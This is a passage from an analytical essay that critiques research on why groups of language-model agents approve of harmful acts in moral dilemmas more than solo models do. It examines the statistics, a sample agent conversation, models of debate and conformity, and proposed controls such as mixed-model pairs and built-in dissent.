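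The estimates also rest on only nine statements. Llama's estimate of −5.36 means that the odds of a higher rating are more than 200 times lower in groups, so an 80% chance of a rating of 5 or more would fall to about 2%. An effect that large suggests that solo and group answers to some statements hardly overlapped, which can happen when a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

The human readers rated too few arguments about instrumental harm to provide a useful check on the models' ratings. Across the six they read, the correlation between the models' ratings and the readers' utilitarian ratings was −0.39, with a 95% interval from about −0.91 to 0.62. That range includes both strong agreement and strong disagreement.

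### Dilemmas from real history

In 2023, the psychologists Anita Körner and Roland Deutsch published a set of moral dilemmas based on historical events. Keshmirian and colleagues used these dilemmas to compare choices about killing one person to save many with choices that involve other kinds of harm or a trade-off between resources.

Groups gave higher ratings than solo models on both kinds of dilemma. The overall estimate was 2.12 in log-odds, an odds ratio of about 8.3, which would raise a 30% chance of a rating of 5 or more to about 78%. The July estimate for personal dilemmas was much smaller, at 0.594. The standard error printed for the overall estimate, 0.29, doesn't match its z-value of 9.23, which implies one of 0.23, but the rise is highly significant either way.

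The rise on dilemmas without killing suggests that the shift doesn't require an act as shocking as pushing a man off a bridge. If discussion only weakened a reluctance to endorse killing, ratings of non-lethal choices should have changed much less. But the team gives only the combined estimate, so the effect on killing could have been several times larger. They also say that the models showed "divergent patterns" and refer readers to an appendix, which has no table of these results.

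Models may also recognise a real event and know facts that the dilemma leaves out, such as what happened afterward or how historians judged the decision. Agents in a discussion could then bring up consequences that a solo model had missed, which they can hardly do with Greene's short invented stories. Comparing famous events with obscure ones would test this.

Körner and Deutsch's set also includes deontological dilemmas, but the team reports results only for the utilitarian ones. If the deontological dilemmas describe people who followed a rule even though it led to a worse outcome, they would directly test leniency. Groups should rate those decisions lower than solo models do if they have become more utilitarian, and higher if they have become more lenient.

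### The wording of the arguments

In studies of people, deontological verdicts tend to go with emotional language, concrete words and arguments about harm. Keshmirian and colleagues measured these features in the models' arguments, along with signs that a speaker is open to other views. They concluded that none of these measures explains the shift.

MoralBERT, a language model that estimates how likely a text is to frame an issue in terms of harm, scored the models' arguments. Arguments that scored higher on harm came with slightly lower acceptability ratings, the same direction as in people. The correlation was −0.19 for solo models and −0.16 for both pairs and triads, so harm scores account for less than 4% of the variation in the ratings.

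A correlation this small can't easily explain the shift. Even if talking less about harm does raise ratings, a fall of one standard deviation in harm language would raise them by only about 0.17 standard deviations. Harm language would have to fall by about two standard deviations to raise ratings by a third of a standard deviation. The team doesn't report how much it fell, if at all. MoralBERT's errors could hide a stronger relation, though, so this makes a large role for harm language less likely but doesn't rule it out.

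The concreteness test was unlikely to detect an effect. The team scored words from 1 for the most abstract, such as "freedom", to 5 for the most concrete, such as "rock", and averaged the scores in each argument. The averages all fell between about 2.0 and 2.6, hardly differed between solo models and groups, and had correlations between −0.04 and 0.08 with the ratings. An average over a whole argument includes many common words, which may hide differences in how vividly the model describes the victim.

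The discussion messages contained fewer hedges, fewer expressions of positive emotion and fewer uses of "I" than the solo arguments. These features make people seem receptive, and the team had predicted that agents would sound more receptive in discussions because their opinions changed. The discussion messages also contained less negation and less explicit reasoning, two features that make people seem unreceptive. The team calls the discussions "more impoverished" than the solo arguments.

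Agents can therefore change their ratings a lot without sounding open to persuasion. One reason may be that the software's markers come from arguments between people who disagree, whereas copies of one model usually begin with similar views. In the wartime conversation, the agents praised each other constantly and had little to argue about.

The models' emotional language did change. On their poster, Keshmirian and colleagues describe a shift from disgust to fear and cite research linking both emotions to utilitarian choices in people. The July figures from the automatic classifier support the fall in disgust much better than the rise in fear, which was only 4 percentage points.

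A second classifier, which distinguishes 27 emotions, labelled 82% of the same solo arguments neutral, compared with 37% for the first. In groups, the neutral share fell to 62%, whereas it had risen with the first classifier. "Approval" rose from 12% to 33%, and "disapproval" fell from 4% to 1%. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret both classifiers' results as a shift away from negative emotions and toward positive ones.

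The rise in approval may have little to do with the dilemmas. When an agent writes that it appreciates another agent's thoughtful analysis, the classifier can't distinguish this from approval of killing someone. This doesn't happen with solo models, which have no other agents to praise. Removing the sentences that mention other agents and classifying the rest would show how much of the rise remains.

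Even a real fall in disgust would not show what caused the ratings to rise, because a model that rates an act at 5 will usually write about it with less disgust than one that rates it at 2, whatever led to the higher rating. The timing would be more informative. If disgust fell in one round and ratings rose in the next, a weaker reaction against harm would be a more plausible cause than if both changed in the same round. The team could also compare personal and impersonal dilemmas. If disgust fell equally in both, the fall could not explain why ratings rose only on personal dilemmas.

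### Whether models differ from people

In both abstracts, Keshmirian and colleagues say that the shift has a different mechanism in models than in people. For the human mechanism, they rely on *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, which found that groups differed from individuals only in their sensitivity to consequences.

That result comes from fitting the CNI model to people's judgments, whereas the results for language models come from comparing ratings. The two methods could give different results even if people and models had changed in the same way. In July, the team wrote that the pooled results for models mirrored the human ones, because people in groups become more utilitarian when norms are not at stake. The human result is broader, since a general rise in sensitivity to consequences should also appear when acting breaks a norm.

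Much of the claimed difference comes from comparing an average with individual cases. The human result averages over many groups, some of which may have become less attached to norms while others became readier to act. The team examined each language model separately, so differences between models are visible. To show that models are more varied than people, researchers would need to compare the variation between models with that between human groups.

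There is better evidence that the models differ from one another. In the July questionnaire on acts and omissions, Qwen3's and Qwen2.5's judgments of harmful acts changed a lot in opposite directions, though possible errors in the table of results make this less reliable. Six models with different training are also unlikely to all change for exactly the same reason. But a difference between two models in one questionnaire doesn't show what caused the change in either.

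A proper comparison would give the same CNI scenarios to people and models, alone and in groups, and ask for yes/no answers. Researchers could then estimate *C*, *N* and *I* for each model and for people, check that the formulas fit, and test whether discussion changed the estimates by different amounts in people and models. They would have to reverse the wording of half the questions, because many models tend to answer "no" regardless of what the question means, and this tendency would otherwise appear in the CNI estimates as a moral preference.

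## Whether the conversation itself pushes ratings upward

Keshmirian and colleagues print one conversation in full, about the enemy doctor and the two children, which shows how ratings changed between the questionnaires given before and after the discussion. Two agents took turns, and their twelve ratings were, in order, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6. In the private reflections afterward, the first agent gave a 7 and the second a 6.

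### What each message adds

If better arguments raised the ratings, new reasons should appear where the ratings rise.

| Message | Agent | Rating | New material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First | 2 | Complicity and guilt, the chance to save one child, the threat that forces the choice |
| 2 | Second | 3 | Lasting trauma for the parent and the surviving child, a call for empathy over strict judgment |
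| 3 | First | 4 | None |
| 4 | Second | 5 | "Moral resilience", the human capacity to heal |
| 5 | First | 5 | Possible growth after the trauma |
| 6 | Second | 5 | A claim that traditional moral frameworks may not apply |
| 7 | First | 5 | None |
| 8 | Second | 6 | "Personal growth and transformation", which expands on message 5 |
| 9 | First | 6 | None |
| 10 | Second | 6 | "Collective" growth instead of "personal" |
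| 11 | First | 6 | None |
| 12 | Second | 6 | None; repeats message 10 almost word for word |
| Private | First | 7 | None |
| Private | Second | 6 | None |

The trauma that the second agent brought up is a harm, so it is not an obvious reason to approve more. In message 4, the same agent reinterpreted the trauma as "moral resilience", its name for the parent's attempt to preserve love and humanity in a situation designed to destroy both. The phrase appears in every later message and in both private reflections.

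The agents also treated complexity as a reason for approval. In message 3, the first agent wrote that its rating of 2 may have understated how complex the case was. In message 8, the second agent wondered whether their ratings of 5 still understated it. But the scale measures acceptability, and a complex act can deserve a 2. The clearest example is the first agent's private reflection, in which the agent calls 6 accurate and then gives a 7 for the same reasons.

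In this one chosen example, the rating rises four points, from 2 to 6. That is about eight times the average rise on personal dilemmas, if that average is roughly half a point. The transcript therefore shows what can happen in a discussion, but not how often it happens.

### Averaging, neutral drift and polarisation

Agents who read each other's ratings might simply average them. An agent's next rating would then be:

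next rating = *w* × own last rating + (1 − *w*) × the other's last rating

where *w* is between 0 and 1. The result always lies between the two ratings, so agents that start at 2 and 3 can never reach 4. The second agent's 3 isn't a pure starting opinion, since it had already read the first message, and it might have given a higher rating on its own. But averaging also fails across the whole experiment. If agents gave high and low ratings the same weight, group ratings would on average equal solo ratings, and on personal dilemmas they were higher.

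Drift toward the neutral point of 4 would raise low ratings, but never above 4. If each message moved the rating half of the remaining distance to 4, a rating of 2 would become 3, then 3.5, then 3.75. The agents in the wartime conversation, however, reached 5 in the fourth message.

Neutral drift fits the averages much better, because all six models averaged below 4 on personal dilemmas when they answered alone, and most probably stayed below 4 in groups. Researchers could test neutral drift on dilemmas that solo models rate above 4 on average. Discussion should lower those ratings if neutral drift is correct and raise them if there is a general upward push. Researchers should select the dilemmas by solo average rather than by the first rating in each conversation, because an unusually high first rating tends to be followed by lower ones through chance alone.

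*Group polarisation* is the tendency of groups to move further in the direction their members already favor. It could explain why the agents' ratings rose from 5 to 6, after they had come to approve, but not why they rose from 2 to 5. Polarisation should have moved agents that started at 2 toward 1, but ratings rose in both the transcript and the averages.

Polarisation could still explain the increase if the initial direction is measured by the arguments instead of the rating. The first message discusses the parent's duress at length and calls the choice slightly more acceptable because of it. If that text sounds more forgiving than its rating of 2, the second agent may have amplified its leniency and ignored the rating. Researchers could check this by removing the ratings from opening messages and asking readers to guess them. If readers usually guessed too high, the text of the first message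 would already be pushing ratings upward.

### How similar agents settle on one idea

In 2024, Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, published a mathematical account of how copies of a model influence each other. They assume that a model infers an underlying idea, or *latent concept*, from what it reads, and that its reply depends on that concept. After a model has read a question and *n* replies, the weight it gives to a concept is proportional to:

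P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(reply 1 | concept) × … × P(reply *n* | concept)

The first two factors describe the model on its own. The others describe how the replies skew its answer.

Suppose a model could apply either of two concepts to the wartime dilemma, that the parent does something terrible or that something terrible happens to the parent. Suppose also that the model, working alone, gives the first concept four times the weight of the second, and that each message about duress is twice as likely under the second. After two such messages the concepts have equal weight, and after five the second has eight times the weight of the first. A message that only repeats an earlier reason counts as much in this calculation as one that gives a new reason.

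Estornell and Liu prove that the chance of the leading concept changing between rounds approaches zero as the number of identical agents grows. They also prove that as more replies share a concept, that concept eventually determines the next reply, regardless of the question.

Both results hold in the limit of very large groups, but the moral discussions had only two or three agents. Estornell and Liu's agents read only the replies from the previous round, while the agents in the moral discussions read the whole discussion so far. A dozen similar messages from two agents might therefore have somewhat the same effect as similar replies from a dozen agents, though the theorems don't cover that case.

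The theory explains why agents stop changing their minds better than it explains why they end up approving of the act. If all the copies start with a concept that condemns the act, they should settle on condemnation. Estornell and Liu show that accuracy on factual questions similarly falls as more agents share a misconception. The theory predicts a rise in ratings only if early messages already favor excusing the act, as the opening message in the transcript may do.

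### Debate as a process with no direction

A group's ratings can also shift in individual conversations without shifting on average. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models debate as a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. For example, a gambler's money goes up and down over a series of fair bets, but the gambler can't expect it to rise.

In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself, regardless of whether the answer is any good.

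Imagine two agents that each start with a weight of 3 on "acceptable" and 7 on "unacceptable", so each has a 30% chance of answering "acceptable". After they answer, three things can happen:

| "Acceptable" answers | Probability | New chance of "acceptable" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49% | 3/12 = 25% |
| 1 | 42% | 4/12 = 33.3% |
| 2 | 9% | 5/12 = 41.7% |

The new chances, weighted by how likely each case is, still average 30%. One pair may move toward approval during discussion, but other pairs will move away from it.

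Choi and colleagues state the result for the correct answer to a question, but the calculation works for any answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, the expected chance of each rating would stay the same, and so would the expected average rating. The result holds only if each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. Copies of one model meet this condition if they start from the same weights and all read the same answers.

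The evidence against a martingale therefore comes from the averages, not from a single conversation that rises from 2 to 6, especially one that researchers picked as an illustration. If discussion had no direction, falls in some conversations should have cancelled out rises in others. On personal dilemmas they did not, and the average rise is too large for chance to be a good explanation, even after correcting for related ratings.

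Choi and colleagues tested their model of debate on arithmetic, medicine, commonsense reasoning and other tasks, with five agents per debate. They describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, as the model predicts. The accuracy of the majority's answer varied more. On arithmetic, for example, it fell from 76% after two rounds to 67% after five in groups of Qwen2.5 7B. Debate between copies of the same language model therefore doesn't automatically produce a rise like the one in the moral ratings.

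### What would give a debate a direction

Choi and colleagues deliberately biased one version of their debates toward correct answers. An agent that gave the correct answer had to keep it, while agents with wrong answers could still change theirs. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 0.50 to 0.68. This isn't a practical method, because someone must already know the answers, but it shows how much a group's results can shift when changes go mostly in one direction. If agents often raise a moral rating and rarely lower one, the average will rise for the same reason. In the wartime conversation, neither agent lowered its rating.

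Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add another source of direction to the model. After reading the other answers, an agent also adds weight based on its own assessment, which they call its private critique. With *p* as the chance of an answer, the expected chance after the next round is:

expected new *p* = *p* + δ / (old total weight + weight added this round)

Here δ is the extra weight the critique gives the answer beyond its existing share *p*. The process is a martingale when δ is zero, but if δ stays positive, *p* rises on average in every round.

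The two agents from the earlier example can show what this means for moral ratings. Suppose each agent's critique adds a total weight of 1 per round, either split equally between the answers or placed entirely on "acceptable". The expected chance of "acceptable" then changes as follows:

| After round | No critique | Evenly split critique | Critique always favors "acceptable" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
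| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| 2 | 30% | 33% | 39% |
| 4 | 30% | 34% | 45% |
| 6 | 30% | 36% | 49% |

The starting weights are invented, so the percentages are not predictions. But the middle column shows that an agent that gives equal credit to both sides in every message raises approval of any act that models usually reject, even though this seems fair. This is neutral drift again, because an evenly split critique can raise approval to 50% but no further. Agents can go past the neutral point on average, as they did in the wartime conversation, only if the critiques favor approval.

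The rises also get smaller, because each new message makes up a smaller share of the total weight. Liu and colleagues prove that if δ stays above some fixed amount, the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The wartime ratings fit this pattern, rising by three points over the first four messages and by one over the next eight, although they also had less room to rise as they approached the scale's maximum of 7.

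Liu and colleagues wanted to train agents whose critiques favor correct answers. In mathematics, a program can check which answers are correct, but moral dilemmas have no such check. A critique could favor approval because approval is better supported or because chatbots tend to use sympathetic language rather than condemn, and the formula would be the same in both cases.

### Agreeing with others

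In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing others give it. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested language models for a similar effect in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. They had 11 models answer 3,299 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after six other agents had answered.

The table gives the share of questions that the largest model in each of five series got right alone but wrong in the group. In the second column, the other agents answered just one question and got it wrong. In the third, they got several earlier questions right and then the last one wrong. In the fourth, they got the earlier questions wrong and the last one right.

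| Model | One wrong round | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

In the last column, the other agents gave the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, so the figure measures disagreement with the group, even though Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates. They attribute the disagreement to the model's distrust of agents that had been wrong before. The column supports the claim that earlier messages affect later answers more than the claim that models follow the majority.

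Models followed the group's wrong answers more often after more discussion. After one earlier round in which the other agents had been right, Llama 3 70B followed their wrong answer on 33.9% of the questions it could answer correctly alone. After five such rounds, it did so on 44.4%. Larger models were usually more independent. Qwen2 7B followed a single round of wrong answers 95.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2 72B.

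These models are from 2023 and 2024. The questions had correct answers that the other agents unanimously contradicted, whereas a group of copies discussing a moral dilemma has no planted majority. The experiment shows that agents can give up answers they would have given alone, but it gives little evidence of how often copies of a newer model do so when their initial ratings are already close.

Conformity also explains only part of the wartime conversation. Counting the private 7, there were six occasions on which an agent raised its own rating:

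- In messages 3 and 4, each agent moved one point past the other. The first went from 2 to 4 when the second was at 3, and the second then went from 3 to 5.
- In messages 5 and 9, the first agent moved to exactly the second agent's rating.
- In message 8 and in the first agent's private reflection, the agents already agreed and one of them went higher anyway.

Only the rating changes in messages 5 and 9 look like conformity. The others look more like what happens when agreeable agents have to keep talking. The prompt required a detailed contribution in every round, and an agent that agrees with the last message can meet that requirement by adding something on the same side. In message 4, for example, the second agent endorsed the first agent's revised rating of 4 and then gave a 5.

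The fixed number of rounds makes this more likely. In the debates that Estornell and Liu analyse, the agents stop once they reach a consensus. Under that rule, the wartime conversation would have ended after message 5, when both agents gave a rating of 5. Instead, they had to write seven more messages, and both finished at 6.

If agents amplify whatever was said last, ratings could fall as easily as rise, so something else must set the initial direction. This may be the second agent's first reply. If chatbots tend to soften firm judgments, and the opening judgment on personal dilemmas is usually condemnation, the first change will usually be upward. Researchers could test this by writing the second message themselves, with a rating one point below the first in half of the conversations and one point above it in the rest. If later ratings moved in the same direction as the planted message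 in both groups, the agents would be amplifying the first reply. If ratings rose in both groups, the push toward approval would be stronger than the effect of that reply.

### Text that changes answers without a discussion

More recent models change their moral answers too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models from different families argued opposite sides of 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about safety for ten rounds. Before and after each debate, every model chose between two opposing statements. GPT-5 switched in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B in 24.4%.

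On a scale from 0 to 100, the four models' average movement away from their original positions ranged from 13 to 29 points. Polarisation would have moved them the other way. Part of this movement may be random, however, because an answer that happens to be extreme is likely to be followed by a less extreme one. The opponents also had instructions to disagree, unlike the copies in the moral discussions. Geng and colleagues don't sort the changes into utilitarian and deontological ones, so their results show that debate can move moral answers a lot, but not in which direction.

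They also tested models that only read political and historical works with a conservative or progressive leaning, up to 80,000 words long. The questions were about political issues such as gun control, and reading changed 13.5% of GPT-5's answers, 18.4% of Claude 4 Sonnet's and 27.2% of Grok 4's.

Claude changed its answers almost as often after reading a long text on the subject as after a debate. The two figures come from different questions, so the comparison is rough, but a model evidently doesn't need a conversation partner to change its answers. The texts were far from neutral, so the results don't isolate the effect of length.

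Random variation between a model's first and second answers doesn't easily explain the changes. When GPT-5 did its own web research on the political topics instead of reading an assigned text, it changed only 1.7% of its answers. If it often switched answers at random, that figure should have been higher.

When one model tried to persuade another, stated opinions changed mostly in the first few rounds, while choices of action kept changing for longer. Ratings in the wartime conversation also changed early, reaching 5 by the fourth message. This suggests that final ratings alone would miss most of the process. Because Keshmirian and colleagues asked for a rating in every message, they could plot the average rating by round and by speaking order to see whether the rise comes mainly from the first reply.

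### What private ratings can show

In the first Munich experiment, people's private ratings returned almost exactly to their earlier level after the discussion. The models' private ratings stayed high. The two tests are too different to show that people only went along with the group while the models were persuaded.

A person who rates a story again after a discussion remembers their own first opinion and, imperfectly, what the others said. The model's prompt contains the whole discussion but not its solo answer. For the wartime conversation, that is roughly 5,000 words of increasingly favorable text.

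Keeping the transcript in the prompt makes the discussion hard for the model to forget, but deleting it entirely would not make the comparison fair. The prompt would then be nearly the same as in the solo condition, so the ratings would return to the solo level whatever had happened in the discussion. A closer match to the human test would be to give the model a short summary of the arguments, without ratings or praise, along with its original solo rating.

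People and models may differ less than the first Munich experiment implies. In the second German experiment, more than half of the rise remained when people judged in private, and Germar found that discussion changed people's later private judgments.

The private 7 in the transcript counts against the idea that the first agent raised its public ratings only to please the other agent. If it had, its rating should have fallen once nobody else would see it, but it rose. However, an agent that was just continuing the pattern of rising numbers would also write 7 after a series of 6s, so the private rating isn't evidence of persuasion.

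### Controls that would isolate the conversation

The experiment has no condition in which a solo model reads a long text before it answers. Researchers could add several, using a neutral text or different parts of an existing transcript.

| What the solo model reads first | What a rise in its rating would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| A neutral text as long as the discussion | Length alone raises ratings |
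| The ratings without the arguments | The numbers set a pattern that the model continues |
| Each argument once, without ratings or praise | The reasons raise ratings |
| The arguments with all their repetitions, but no ratings | Repetition matters, if the rise is larger than with each argument once |
| The full transcript, presented as a discussion between strangers | Reading is enough, if the rise is as large as in a group |

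Reading the arguments once is the most important of these conditions. If it produced the whole shift, the form of the conversation wouldn't be needed to explain it, though the outcome explanation and the weaker-rules explanation would both remain possible. If it produced almost no shift while the full transcript produced a large one, the reasons alone couldn't explain why ratings rise.

None of this would require much new data. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 140 independent ratings per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. Covering many dilemmas and all six models would take more ratings, but probably far fewer than the original experiment collected. Reusing the existing transcripts would also let every condition draw on the same discussions.

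## What happens when the members of the group differ

In the main experiment, every group consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions. According to *Collaboration Gap* (2026), most research on models that work together uses such groups or a limited selection of different models. For the revised version of their study, Keshmirian and colleagues also had a single model debate itself, paired different models, and told some agents which moral theory to follow. They call these tests "post-hoc", which suggests they planned them after seeing the main result, so the tests are more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

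### One model debating itself

Keshmirian and colleagues used self-debate to check whether extra reflection alone raises the ratings. Their poster describes the test but gives no result. A second-hand summary of the study reports that self-debate produced no significant shift, but includes no estimate. The summary gets at least one detail wrong, because it presents the overall estimate of 0.31 as the figure for personal dilemmas. Its claim about self-debate is plausible but provisional without the numbers.

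A real effect could also produce a non-significant result. The estimates for individual models in the main experiment had standard errors of up to 0.17. With a standard error of 0.17, an estimate of 0.3 would not be significant, but the true effect could be slightly above 0.6, which is more than GPT-4.1's shift in groups. Comparing self-debate directly with group discussion would be more informative than comparing it with zero.

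If the summary is right, longer reflection is not enough to explain the shift, which counts against the idea that models only need time to correct a hasty first reaction. The form of the conversation and shared responsibility would both remain possible causes.

A second copy of a model has the same information as the first. If discussion between copies raises ratings and self-debate does not, the cause must be in the text the model receives. For example, the discussion prompt attributes earlier messages to someone else and includes a request for consensus.

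The tone also differs. Self-debate calls for criticism, while the agents in the wartime conversation mostly praised each other. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, criticism strengthened the models' lean toward inaction, which would lower the rating in a sacrificial dilemma. Longer reflection might therefore have raised the ratings in self-debate while criticism lowered them again.

Researchers could isolate the role of the other agent by giving a model the same transcript twice, once described as its own drafts and once as messages from a partner. The arguments would be identical, so any difference between the final ratings would come from how the transcript was described.

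### Pairs of different models

The next table gives the results for pairs. A positive estimate means that pairs approved of the harm more than solo models did. The last two columns convert the estimates the same way as for the main experiment.

| Pair | Estimate | Standard error | Odds ratio | A 30% chance of 5 or more becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 0.29 | 0.07 | 1.34 | 36% |
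| Different models | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 24% |
| Different sizes | 1.40 | 0.17 | 4.06 | 63% |

According to the second-hand summary, pairing models from different families weakened the shift. But the heading of the poster's table suggests that it compares groups with solo models, in which case the estimate of −0.30 for mixed groups would be a reversal. If the comparison was instead with same-model pairs, the two estimates would add up to almost zero and the shift would disappear.

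Keshmirian and colleagues do not name the paired models on the poster. The summary mentions two copies of GPT-4.1 as an example of a same-model pair, which is odd because GPT-4.1 did not shift significantly in pairs in the main experiment. The estimate of 0.29 is also much lower than the main experiment's 0.736 for pairs on personal dilemmas. The follow-up probably used different dilemmas, a different set of models, or both.

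It matters which models were paired because solo ratings vary so much between models. A fair test would compare a mixed pair's ratings with the average of its two members' solo ratings. If Keshmirian and colleagues instead compared mixed pairs with the solo ratings of all six models, the choice of members could produce an estimate of −0.30 even if discussion had no effect.

The solo ratings in the July version show how large this error could be. On the regression's scale, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 together average about 0.53 below the mean of the six models, while Gemma 3 and QwQ average about 0.83 above it. A pair whose members kept their solo ratings in discussion would appear to have shifted by that amount. The regression could not correct for this because it has no term for the language model.

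Chance is a smaller worry. Assuming the regression used one final rating per agent, the standard errors would grow by a factor of only 1.41 even if the two ratings in each pair always matched. The estimates for same-model and mixed pairs would still be about 3.0 and 2.7 standard errors from zero.

If the baseline was fair, the fall in the average rating of mixed pairs means that either the model that gave the lower rating persuaded its partner more, or both models became stricter. Meeting halfway would have left the average unchanged. A model that holds firmly to a rule against killing could have either effect. The result fits poorly with the idea that different models raise ratings by pointing out different consequences.

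Some models also respond more than others to the debate instructions, as Gemini did in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. Part of a mixed pair's shift could therefore come from one member's reaction to the prompt rather than to the other member. Comparing each agent's ratings in each round with its solo ratings would show which model shifted and when.

*One Axis No Brake* shows that mixing models does not reliably improve debate on other tasks either. Different models can still share a misconception, and a mixed group has no advantage on questions where they do.

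### Pairs of different sizes

The sources conflict on pairs of large and small models. The summary describes the estimate of 1.40 as a reversal toward deontological verdicts, but the poster lists it in the same table as the other two estimates, where a positive number means a utilitarian shift. The summary's reading of 1.40 is also inconsistent with its description of 0.29 as a rise and −0.30 as a weakening.

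The estimate therefore most likely means that pairs of models of different sizes became much more utilitarian. In their final abstract, Keshmirian and colleagues mention compositions that "enhance or mitigate the effect", which fits this reading but doesn't confirm it. The row contains another error, though. An estimate of 1.40 with a standard error of 0.17 gives a z-value of about 8.2, but the poster lists 9.28. A wrong sign is less likely than a misprinted standard error, but it remains possible.

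If the rise is real, diversity in general does not counter the shift, since these pairs also combined different models. Small models might contribute to the rise by being more agreeable, since they usually conformed more than large ones in Weng and colleagues' experiment. A small model that agrees with every step could lead its large partner to keep raising its rating. Conformity alone would not produce the rise, because a small model that only copied its partner would raise the average only if the partner's rating was higher.

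The choice of baseline could also make the shift look larger than it was. This would happen if the small models already gave higher ratings than the large models when alone, and the pairs were compared only with the large models' solo ratings. The poster lists no solo ratings for the small models.

The summary suggests that mixing different models may be enough to counter the shift. A developer who did this by adding a small model to a large one might instead make the shift several times larger.

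### Agents told which ethics to follow

Keshmirian and colleagues also instructed agents to reason in a deontological, utilitarian or neutral way. During the discussion, pairs of deontological agents moved toward utilitarian ratings by 0.377 (p = 0.010), while pairs with one deontological and one utilitarian agent moved away from utilitarian ratings by 0.323 (p < 0.0001).

These figures measure the change from the first round to the joint rating, so they are not comparable with the estimates for different models, which use solo ratings as the baseline. The first-round ratings may already reflect one agent's influence on another. If the agents took turns, as in the wartime conversation, the second had read the first's argument before giving any rating.

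Agents told to follow moral rules still shifted toward the utilitarian verdict. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that giving agents different moral frameworks is a promising way to undo the shift, because ratings fell in mixed pairs. But both results could have a simpler cause, since agents told to follow a theory may start with extreme ratings and then drift toward more moderate ones.

In the simplest version, every agent moves a fraction *k* of the way toward the same target rating. The pair's average then changes by:

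change = *k* × (target − starting average)

The next table applies this to imaginary agents and compares it with two other processes. Deontological agents start with a rating of 2 and utilitarian agents with a rating of 6. The second row uses a target of 3, which is close to the models' average ratings when they judge personal dilemmas alone.

| Process | Two deontological agents | One of each | Two utilitarian agents |
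| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each moves a quarter of the way to 4 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Each moves a quarter of the way to 3 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Each rises by a quarter of a point | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Utilitarian moves halfway to its partner's rating, deontologist a quarter of the way | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

A pull toward the neutral rating of 4 raises the ratings of two deontological agents, but it lowers the average rating of a mixed pair only if that average starts above 4, as it would if the utilitarian agent started at 7 and the deontological one at 2. A pull toward the model's usual rating of about 3 produces both results without requiring the mixed pair to start above 4. The agents could move toward their usual rating if they followed their assigned theory less and less as the transcript grew.

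The remaining processes each explain only one result. A general push toward approval explains the result for two deontological agents, while a utilitarian agent that concedes more explains the result for mixed pairs. Together, the two processes could produce the published pattern, so the results don't rule out a real push toward approval.

Results from pairs of utilitarian agents would help to show why ratings shift, but the poster reports none. Their ratings should fall if agents drift toward moderate ratings, and stay level or rise if discussion pushes agents toward approval. The test would work best on dilemmas that these agents first rate 5 or 6, because a rating of 7 can't go higher.

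Another useful control would be a single agent that has an assigned theory but no partner. It would rate a dilemma, read a long neutral text and rate the dilemma again. If its rating changed as much as it does in a pair, the partner's arguments would not be needed to explain the change.

Even a genuine fall in mixed pairs' approval ratings would not show that mixing undoes the original shift. In the second row of the table, the mixed pair's average rating falls from 4 to 3.75, which is still higher than an ordinary solo model's rating of 3. Keshmirian and colleagues would need to compare the pair's final ratings with those of a solo model that has no assigned theory.

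### Whether to build in dissent

In July, Keshmirian and colleagues proposed adding "adversarial or dissenting voices" to groups. A dissenter might interrupt the kind of mutual agreement that raised the ratings in the wartime conversation. How well this works probably depends on what the dissenter argues for.

A permanent deontologist would argue in every case against breaking moral rules. This might lower ratings on personal dilemmas, but it might also do so on impersonal ones, where discussion between copies had no measurable effect. The developer would then have replaced one shift with another. In a hospital, a deontologist agent that saw a duty to treat everyone the same way might oppose a justified decision to give scarce medicine to the patients who would benefit most.

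A devil's advocate, which opposes whatever the group currently favors, could cause the shift it is meant to prevent, even though it seems more neutral. Models answering alone usually disapprove of direct harm, so the devil's advocate would begin by defending it. In Liu and colleagues' model of debate, even a balanced critique gradually raises approval of an act that most agents reject.

In human groups, too, Curşeu and colleagues linked some kinds of dissent to more utilitarian verdicts and other kinds to less utilitarian ones. Those associations don't predict what models will do, but they give no reason to assume that disagreement will stop a group from setting moral rules aside.

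Dissent can still be useful despite the serious objection that a mixed group replaces one bias with another, because a developer may have good reason to prefer one kind of error. If a medical system must not recommend sacrificing a patient, an agent that defends this rule helps even though it makes the group more cautious elsewhere. But the developer is then choosing a moral position for the group and should judge the dissenter by whether it enforces that position.

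A system could also skip discussion and take the median of independent ratings from several models. This would prevent the models from influencing one another, but they would miss any good arguments the others could have offered, and the median would still depend on which models the developer chose. As a baseline, it would show whether a discussion with built-in dissent does better than no discussion.

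### Testing groups as well as single models

Keshmirian and colleagues also call for moral tests that measure both individual and collective judgment. The case for this proposal is stronger because it doesn't depend on what causes the shift or whether the shift is an error.

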